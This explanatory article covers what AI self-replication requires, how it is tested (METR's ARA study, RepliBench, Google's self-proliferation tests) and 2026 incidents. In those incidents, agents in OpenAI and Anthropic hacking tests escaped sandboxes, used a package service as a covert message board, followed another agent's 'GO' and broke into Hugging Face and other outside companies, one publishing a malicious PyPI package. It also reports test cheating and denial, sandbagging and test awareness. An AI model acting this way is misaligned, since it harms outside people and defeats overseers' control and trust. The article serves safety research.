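# What an AI system would need to copy itself, spread or publish online without human direction

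## What has to be copied, and what access the copying needs

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, with no person carrying out the steps. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers study it because a developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but not a copy running on someone else's. The system is usually an agent, which is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use websites over many steps. A smaller question is whether an agent can publish something online when no person told it to. Publishing requires little more than an account and an internet connection. Replication requires much more, and published tests differ widely in how much of what it requires the researchers supplied beforehand.

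In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that would copy itself by drawing parts from a store, assembling a second machine from instructions on a memory tape, and then copying the tape into the new machine. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, of the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that copied itself between computers on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. In November 1988 a program by Robert Tappan Morris became one of the first worms to spread widely on the internet. Worms are programs that spread between computers by themselves, so nobody has to install or start each new copy. Creeper and Morris's worm were small, and a copy needed only an ordinary computer of the right type. The name for the AI version dates from 2023, when ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic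 Autonomous Tasks*, which it described as a pilot study. The paper examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory, and called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA.

### The parts of a running agent

An agent running on a rented server consists of five parts. A copy that lacks any one of them fails, and how it fails depends on which part is missing.

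The weights are the numbers that training produced, stored as a very large file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the nodes of a neural network, and a large model has billions of them. The model cannot run without its weights, and nothing else on the server can reconstruct them. The model also needs inference software, which loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a text into a reply.

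Weights and inference software are enough for the model to answer a question, but to act it also needs a harness, the program that passes text to the model, picks out any commands in the reply, executes them and feeds the results back for the next round. The harness needs instructions, usually a written prompt that sets the task. Without them, a copy would run but sit idle until somebody gave it something to do. Papers differ slightly on whether the instructions are part of the harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, counts the fixed prompt as part of it, whereas *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts, weights and harness as three separate things to copy.

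Finally, the copy needs a machine with enough memory and fast enough processors, which for most capable models means graphics processors (GPUs). *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, adds a layer of stored memory, such as the original's saved notes. A copy can start without these notes, but it will have no record of what the original did.

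The harness affects the outcome more than one might expect. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task. An open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 27 billion parameters completed the task in ten of twelve set-ups. In both failures, the same harness completed the task once the researchers connected its tools differently. A larger open-weight model used 13,588 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in one harness and 322,868 in another, about 24 times as many. One task is weak evidence for any general ranking of harnesses, but these results show that two machines with identical weights can run agents of quite different ability.

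### How large the weights are

Of the things that have to travel, the weights are by far the largest. Their size follows from a short formula, which Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, sets out along with its assumptions:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter here means one weight. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 27 × 10⁹ × 2 = 54 × 10⁹ bytes, or about 54 GB. Software that counts in units of 2³⁰ bytes shows the same file as roughly 50 GiB. Two bytes is a common format, but rounding each number more coarsely makes the file smaller. The cloud provider CoreWeave advises customers to allow 2, 1 or 0.5 GB per billion parameters, depending on the rounding, and describes the loss of accuracy from coarser rounding as minor. The same model takes up 27 GB at one byte per parameter and about 14 GB at half a byte, including the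 small overhead of that format.

Running the model takes more memory than storing it, because the machine must also hold intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would leave 26 GB free. Their larger model, with 122 billion parameters, took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter, and needed two 80 GB GPUs. At two bytes per parameter it would have taken up 244 GB, too much for both GPUs together. Morris's worm of 1988 infected only VAX and Sun computers running one family of the Unix operating system. An AI agent that carries its own weights is limited by memory and processing power, and can run only where there is hardware of this class.

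### Three events that go by one name

People use "self-replication" for events that have little in common technically.

In the mildest case, an agent built on a company's service opens a second session with the same service and gives the new session part of the work. Two instances of the model are now running, but no file has moved. Both sessions run on the company's machines, and the company can end both.

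An agent can also download or copy a model other than its own, install it on a new machine and start it. The result is an independent system, but not a copy of the agent that installed it. Air and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which customers can reach only through their makers' services. The agents installed the weights of a Qwen model.

A model replicates in the strict sense only when its own weights are copied to another machine and run there. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) wrote the working definition that much later research cites. The system must create a running copy on a device it can access, and the copy must have the same functions as the original and be separate from it. "Separate" means that the copy keeps running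 if the original stops, so a second session on a company's service doesn't count. They counted a trial as a success when both the model and the agent software were running on the target and answering incoming requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly requires a complete working replica, made by transferring weights, application code and the surrounding software without human supervision. Air and colleagues separately score whether the replica can copy itself again, which is a stricter test.

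Pan and colleagues also argued that installing somebody else's open model is less dangerous than true self-replication, because the installed model could not go on to replicate. That was a reasonable assumption in early 2025, but the Qwen model that Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT copy has since copied itself in some of their trials. An agent that cannot reach its own weights may therefore still leave behind a less capable system that can replicate. Whether an agent copied itself or installed another model still matters for working out which system is running and who could have stopped it.

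### Why some models cannot reach their own weights

When a business builds an agent on a commercial model, the harness runs on the business's computer. It sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, where the weights are, and receives text in return. Any command in the reply runs on the business's computer. Even complete control of that computer does not give the agent access to the weights, which are in another company's data centre and protected by credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right of access) that the agent does not hold. The model uses the weights to produce its output, but this gives it no more access to the file than any paying customer has.

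For this reason Pan and colleagues chose mainly open models for their trials. They point out that a "replica" using one of OpenAI's service-only models would still have depended on OpenAI's server and would have stopped working if that server shut down. The barrier depends on keeping the agent separate from the weights, so it weakens if an agent works inside the developer's network and holds credentials for the storage there. Protecting the weights then depends on the developer's internal security.

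An agent running on an open-weight model does not need to take its weights from a guarded server. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 on Hugging Face, a public library of models, for anyone to download. An agent running on either model can download a fresh copy of its weights from there, as agents did in some of the runs by Air and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the developer's inability to undo a release among the particular difficulties of open-weight models.

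Bollinger and colleagues question whether weights deserve so much attention. They argue that more and more of a model's ability comes from computation at the moment of use, so theft of the weights is becoming a less central worry than what an agent does through a company's service. Such an agent needs only a laptop and a connection, while one that hosts itself needs serious hardware. But an agent using a company's service sends every step of its reasoning through one of a few large providers, which can notice it and cut it off. A 27-billion-parameter model on a single GPU is weaker, but it doesn't depend on a provider to keep running.

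### Capability, permission, access and propensity

Suppose a shop owner has an agent draft announcements for the shop's page on a social network. The agent writes good posts and can use the site's forms, so it has the capability to publish. The owner has told it to publish them, so it has permission. But it lacks access, because the site accepts posts only from account holders and nobody has given the agent an account.

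If the owner logs in on the browser that the agent controls and later changes the instructions to "drafts only", the agent no longer has permission to publish but still has the access. Only its compliance with the new instruction then keeps it from publishing a draft. Whether and how often an agent in that position posts anyway is a matter of propensity, a term that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses for how often and why AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine human control.

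Capability, access, permission and propensity also need to be kept separate for replication, because results are easy to misread otherwise. Researchers testing capability normally settle the other three in advance. They instruct the agent to replicate, which gives it permission and takes propensity out of the question, and they usually grant some access as well. In the 2023 ARA study, the agents often failed to create accounts on websites, so the testers gave them credentials. Pan and colleagues included access to the target device in their definition of replication. Success in such a test means the system could copy itself when told to, from a prepared starting point, but leaves open whether it would try unasked or could have reached that starting point alone.

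An operator can withdraw permission by editing a prompt, but this works only if the model follows the new instructions. Removing access, by deleting a password or closing a network route, works whatever the model is inclined to do.

### The chain of steps, and how little of it publishing needs

A system that starts in its developer's closed environment must complete six steps in sequence to replicate in the open world. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers most of these steps in four categories: obtaining weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources and persisting.

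| Step | What the system needs | Does publishing a post need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave confinement | A network route out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it | Only if the sandbox blocks the website |
| Obtain the weights | Access to the guarded file, or a public download | No |
| Obtain machines | Suitable GPUs, and money, an account or a way into someone else's computer | No |
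| Install | Inference software, harness and instructions that work together on the new machine | No |
| Spread | A replica that can repeat the process elsewhere | No |
| Persist | Continued access and paid bills, with nobody shutting the copy down | Only while the posting continues |

A system that can usually complete each step may still fail at the whole task most of the time. If it completed each of the six steps four times in five, and the steps were independent, it would complete all six about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The real success rate can be higher, because an agent can often retry a failed step, or lower, because a failure that somebody notices may end the attempt for good. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints "substantial".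 This review's conclusion about replication rests on two studies from 2025.

People can also remove steps from the chain. An operator who gives an agent open internet access removes the first step, and the publisher of an open-weight model removes the second for everyone. Someone who deliberately releases a self-copying agent on rented GPUs removes the first four. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names deliberate release by humans as one way control could be lost.

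An agent that publishes online without human direction needs almost none of what copying requires, because its weights stay on the company's servers and its harness stays where the operator put it. It needs a way to reach a website and an account that the website accepts, and many operators provide both on purpose. The company can end the session and the website can close the account, but neither can retrieve what other people have already read or copied.

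## How the ability to replicate is tested

Researchers test replication in two ways. In a step test, they divide the job into parts, such as renting a server or installing a model, and start the agent fresh on each one. In a whole-chain test, they give the agent a starting point and a goal, and check at the end whether a working copy is running on another machine. The same model can do well on one kind of test and very badly on the other.

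### Step tests and whole-chain tests

Testing each step separately lets researchers assess later steps even when an agent fails an earlier one. If an agent cannot rent a server, they can still find out whether it can install a model, because the installation test begins with a server already running. But this leaves out problems that earlier steps could cause outside the laboratory, where the agent might have rented a server that is too small or forgotten to save a password.

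A whole-chain test keeps those leftovers, and a success is hard to dispute because researchers can inspect the running copy. Air and colleagues ran such tests on servers they had deliberately left vulnerable. However, the result holds only for the route the researchers laid out, and if the agent fails early, the test reveals nothing about the later steps.

According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built RepliBench, a model that cannot pass all the step tests probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes every one might still fail at the whole process. A developer can use the negative result in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, here because it cannot replicate. The argument works only if the tests cover every route, because an agent that cannot open a bank account could still use one that somebody lends it. In whole-chain tests, by contrast,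 a single success proves that replication is possible under the test conditions, while a failure may only mean that the researchers chose a poor harness.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compared a broad test, RepliBench, with a deep one, the Fudan study by Pan and colleagues. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the Fudan study found evidence for the ability and RepliBench found evidence against it. The two results conflict less than this rating suggests. Pan and colleagues gave the system access to the target device, whereas RepliBench also tests whether a model can get past an identity check. A model could well be able to copy itself to a device it can already access but be unable to get past such a check.

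### The early tests, 2023 and 2024

METR's 2023 pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, was a step test. To reach the study's threshold, an agent had to make money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new systems and change a failing strategy. It did not have to steal its own weights, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen them.

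Four agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, each attempted twelve tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system. Others included creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing the small open model GPT-J on a rented server, and writing a script that would restart the agent if its machine rebooted. METR chose tasks that it considered easier than real replication, so that failing them would be evidence that an agent could not replicate.

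The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, two made a phone call through a web service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks. On the GPT-J task, one agent rented a large server and downloaded the relevant code but got no further, and another did not save the key file for its server. On the restart task, an agent guessed wrongly where its own program was stored, then issued a command that would have shut the program down had it been running there. Agents often had a sensible plan but repeated the same failing command until the overseers ended the run. METR concluded that these agents were far from the threshold, but said the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

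Google ran related tests of what it calls "self-proliferation", which is much the same ability. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, reported that agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed set of tests, in which each challenge had several milestones. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reported how three Google models did on ten challenges with a total of 45 milestones.

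| Model | Challenges completed from start to finish | Challenges with every milestone met | Milestones met | Expert help needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |

The researchers tested the milestones both individually and in sequence, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two test designs. Gemini 1.5 Pro could complete every part of two challenges separately, but it completed neither challenge from start to finish. The last column estimates how many bits of information an expert would have to give the model for it to complete all the challenges, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more than 50% better than Gemini 1.0 Ultra when measured by milestones, but only about 15% better by the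 amount of help it needed. Gemma 2 failed even the easiest challenge, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

### RepliBench

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, remains the most thorough public step test. Its tasks come from an adapted form of fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from an accident and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it. RepliBench treats an AI system replicating in the open world as the accident, splits that outcome into four domains, and keeps splitting until the tasks are small enough to run.

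The first domain is obtaining the weights. In one set of tasks, the agent must move a model's weights to another server despite protections of varying strength. The second domain, obtaining resources, covers money and computing power, and includes signing up with a cloud provider and passing an identity check. The third, replicating onto new computers, includes a task in which the agent must deploy a copy of itself that can then replicate too. The last, persistence, is keeping access to those computers for long periods. AISI ran all the tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

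The tasks form 20 families, each built around one ability, with easier and harder variants. AISI's abstract gives 86 individual tasks and five models. The accompanying blog post gives 65 tasks in its text and 86 in a caption, and says AISI tested seven models. Its chart shows only the five best, which probably explains the difference in the number of models. One AISI web page appears to give the number of task families as "201", but the 1 is a footnote mark following the 20.

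AISI scored the models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. These figures are easy to misread. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a pass@10 of about 52%, which is above the threshold, so the 15 families may include some in which the model nearly always failed.

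Whether pass@10 is the right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An agent installing software on a machine it already controls can fail nine times and try again without necessarily being noticed. An agent that sends a bank nine unconvincing identity documents will probably not get to send a tenth, so the success rate of a single attempt is more informative for tasks like this.

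The models did best when they had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to set up lasting deployments or to get weights past realistic defences. AISI concluded that the models did not pose "a credible threat of self-replication", but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help. The finding of no credible threat was based on a few task families, including the identity check. AISI expected scores on that check to rise substantially soon, because better image generators had appeared since the tests.

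### From step scores to a whole chain

Even high step scores multiply down quickly. For an agent that completes each of eight independent steps 90% of the time, with one try at each, the chance of finishing is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

People often use this arithmetic to argue that step scores exaggerate the danger. There are two good replies to it.

Failures at different steps are rarely independent. An agent that tends to lose passwords, for example, will lose them at several steps. In the extreme case, if a single weakness causes every failure, a run that passes the first step passes them all, so the chance of finishing is the same as the chance of passing the first step, 90%. Partly for this reason, METR gave its agents login details for most tasks in 2023. Otherwise, a single new skill, creating accounts, could have changed many of the results at once.

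The other reply is that agents retry failed steps. If an agent can make a second, independent attempt at any step it fails, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of finishing all eight steps rises from about 43% (0.9⁸) to about 92% (0.99⁸).

But the two replies do not combine well, because retrying helps when failures are random but not when the agent lacks a skill. Consider an agent that completes seven steps 99% of the time and the eighth only 10% of the time. Its average score is 88%, close to that of the agent above, but it finishes the chain just 9% of the time. The 2025 RepliBench results were closer to this pattern, with high scores on many task families and zero on the identity check. In such cases the average is a poor guide, and success depends on whether the agent can find a way around the step it cannot do. It sometimes can. An agent that cannot pass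 a bank's checks, for example, may be able to pay in cryptocurrency, which the models in RepliBench handled well.

There is little measured evidence to support the arithmetic. In Google's 2024 results, models met every milestone of a challenge but still did not complete it, which suggests that combining the steps is itself difficult. However, those models were poor at recovering from errors by today's standards, and nobody has published the same comparison for a 2026 model.

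### Trends, and the lack of newer scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two unnamed models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are average success rates over ten repeats of each task, so they are not comparable with the pass@10 results. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were still better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves onto those computers and staying there. AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

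A model can average 60% by passing each task in six of ten attempts, or by always passing six tasks in ten and always failing the rest. The first kind of model would occasionally finish a chain of such tasks, and more often with retries, while the second would never finish a chain that included a task it could not do.

Scores from different test suites are not comparable either. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, tested eight models in a controlled command-line environment and reported success in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65%). That is close to AISI's figure for the same year, but the tasks were different, so the similarity doesn't show whether the two suites agree.

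These scores are now more than a year old. AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes a great deal on hacking ability but no new RepliBench results. Developers also give replication less prominence in their reports. Google gave self-proliferation its own heading in 2023 and 2024, but the safety summary in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) omits it and covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment.

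METR, which began this line of testing, has made a similar shift. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considered agents that AI companies use internally. These agents may already have much of the access that an agent in a replication test has to obtain.

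METR has also assessed replication indirectly. In November 2025 it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of "rogue replication", because nothing critical had changed in how the model was built, trained or equipped, and its time horizon was in line with the existing trend. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For this model METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

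This argument gets weaker as models improve. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March 2026 the estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. A horizon of under three hours gave some reason to doubt that a model could replicate and survive on its own, but a horizon somewhere between 5 and 66 hours gives little reason, and no published step test has taken its place.

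### What makes a score too low

Refusals lower a model's score even if it could have done the task. In METR's 2023 study, models sometimes refused a task as unethical. Because METR was testing capability rather than propensity, human overseers edited the refusals so that the run could continue. In one run they edited ten, about 6% of the agent's actions. AISI found less obvious forms of avoidance in RepliBench. Some models said they had finished a task without taking any action, others skipped the parts that seemed ethically dubious, and some noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue.

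A model's refusal is an obstacle for customers who use it through a company's service, but only a minor one for people who can download an open model's weights. AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can remove such safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply.

A score can also be low because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. METR found in 2023 that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI's further training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless, not better at replication. AISI says in an appendix to the trends report that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, gives them less computing time than they could use, and does not always build a harness suited to the task. In a 2026 post on agent tests, AISI reported that raising the usual limit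 on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

A model might underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs that they do it unprompted. It found no model reasoning about intending to underperform, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The search could find only what the models had written down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell a test from real use even when it didn't say so. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

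Whether a model recognises a test matters less when researchers are measuring capability, since the result is still sound if the model tries its best. Recognition can ruin a test of propensity, since a model may behave well only because it knows it is being watched. This is a reason for caution about AISI's statement in December 2025 that there was not yet evidence of models replicating spontaneously.

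### What makes a score too high, and the price of realism

A simulated cloud provider is easier to deal with than a real one because it has no fraud department or staff who might become suspicious later. AISI describes the RepliBench tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and warns that success in them may not carry over. Simulation can also make a task harder, because it includes only the routes that its designers thought of, and a capable agent on the open internet might find others.

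Cheating is a newer source of inflated scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of AISI's hacking tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Those were not replication tests, but any test in which a program checks for a sign of success has the same weakness, because an agent may produce the sign without doing the work. A whole-chain test that sends fresh questions to the new copy is harder to cheat on than a step test that checks for a file in the right place.

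More realistic tests would reduce several of these problems, but they are dangerous to run. A fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing an agent onto the internet with instructions to spread, which no responsible laboratory will do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* suggests that strong evidence about real-world behaviour may be impossible to obtain responsibly for the most dangerous abilities.

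Much smaller steps towards realism have already gone wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. By October it could resume most of the work. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited recent disclosures by developers and testers about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

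## Permissions, sandboxes and the agents that got out of them in 2026

An agent needs access to something beyond its own text to do any work, so every sandbox has openings, such as a way to run code, install software or look something up. The sandbox's builders rely on the agent to use each opening only for its intended purpose. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used such openings during tests to break into computers belonging to outsiders.

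### What an agent is allowed to do

An agent usually has a command line, files and a browser. Many tasks need extra software, so it can often also reach a package service, a store of ready-made software components, and sometimes has a credential for it. The agent may have no internet access, a filtering service that fetches pages for it, or an open connection. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described research sandboxes with most of these features, in combinations that varied by task.

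A tool has whatever rights the machine gives it, which can be more than anyone intended. In one OpenAI training run, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights over the machine and used them to change the time. Training rewarded it for completing the task, which makes such behaviour more likely in future.

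An agent with permission to read files can also read any credentials people have carelessly left in them. In July 2026 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Nobody had given the agent a Hugging Face account, but anyone with those credentials could act as the account holders.

OpenAI had also given many of its agents the same credential for the package service so that they could install software. That credential let them write to the service as well, and each agent could read what the others wrote. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore exchange messages without breaking into anything.

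The package service created a second problem because it had to fetch new software from the internet. An agent with no internet connection of its own was only one step away from a machine that had one. An open connection gives an agent the widest reach, because it leads to every public computer, including those outside the exercise.

### The message board inside OpenAI

The OpenAI case began on 8 May 2026, during training, when an agent received a spreadsheet exercise that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. The exercise contained links to Google Drive, which the agent could not open because its sandbox was offline. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get online through the package service. It failed, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it.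 More agents found the note and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, partly by using information from the message board. An OpenAI team saw activity on the board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the package service down completely. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board.

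OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC an agent was on the internet again. By the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of this activity had trained while the first board existed. Wiping that board did not remove what the model had learned from using one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

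Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use to block hacking.

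The agents moved from the sandbox to the package service, then to the internet, and then to an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They used the application as a base. Next they reached Hugging Face, first through ordinary users' accounts and then on the company's own servers. They crossed these boundaries by combining software flaws, some previously unknown, with credentials that other people had left exposed.

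Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went in under 13 hours from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents also published material on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research task used other people's exposed credentials to write a file, create a private dataset and put up two small web applications to relay their internet traffic. In July an agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information. Agents used another dataset, public at the time, to exchange commands and results with the servers they had taken over. They also copied private material into public datasets, including a 16 MB archive of encrypted test data and some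 rows from a private dataset. On 13 July an agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the proposal closed without becoming part of the product. Most of these uploads were used to carry out the attack, and none was text written for people to read.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its investigators had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI detected unusual activity in its internal systems on 19 July, and a few hours later agents gained administrator access to a research cluster there. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted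 Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

### Why the agents went so far

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to find their flags. But they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR judged that they attacked mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

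The agents were therefore only partly pursuing their assigned tasks. They were trying to get a passing score, but their instructions told them to use one particular flaw and no other approach. Some also stopped working on their own task and began gathering access and information for the group. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was wrong. One wrote: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

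Another agent held back because its instructions did not cover real systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. A few agents refused and left, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

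The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they caught these agents making several errors. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its finer details about motives.

### Anthropic's three organisations, and a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of these runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published.

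Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, set up the environment for all the runs. Claude was told that its task was to find a flag on another machine and that it had no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

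Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install packages from. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

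In July, Anthropic called these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, their tendency to act as their developers intend. It partly withdrew that judgement six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. It also concluded that the company had relied too readily on what the models said they believed.

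To test those beliefs, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most similar restarts, which suggests that it had originally stopped partly by luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate. Anthropic acknowledges that a simulation may not predict what a model does on the real internet.

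Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though it left out a separate incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had produced no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### How far this was from replication

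None of these agents is known to have copied itself. Anthropic states that Claude neither exfiltrated itself nor deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI's technical report lists credentials, datasets and source code among the things its agents took, but does not mention agents copying model weights.

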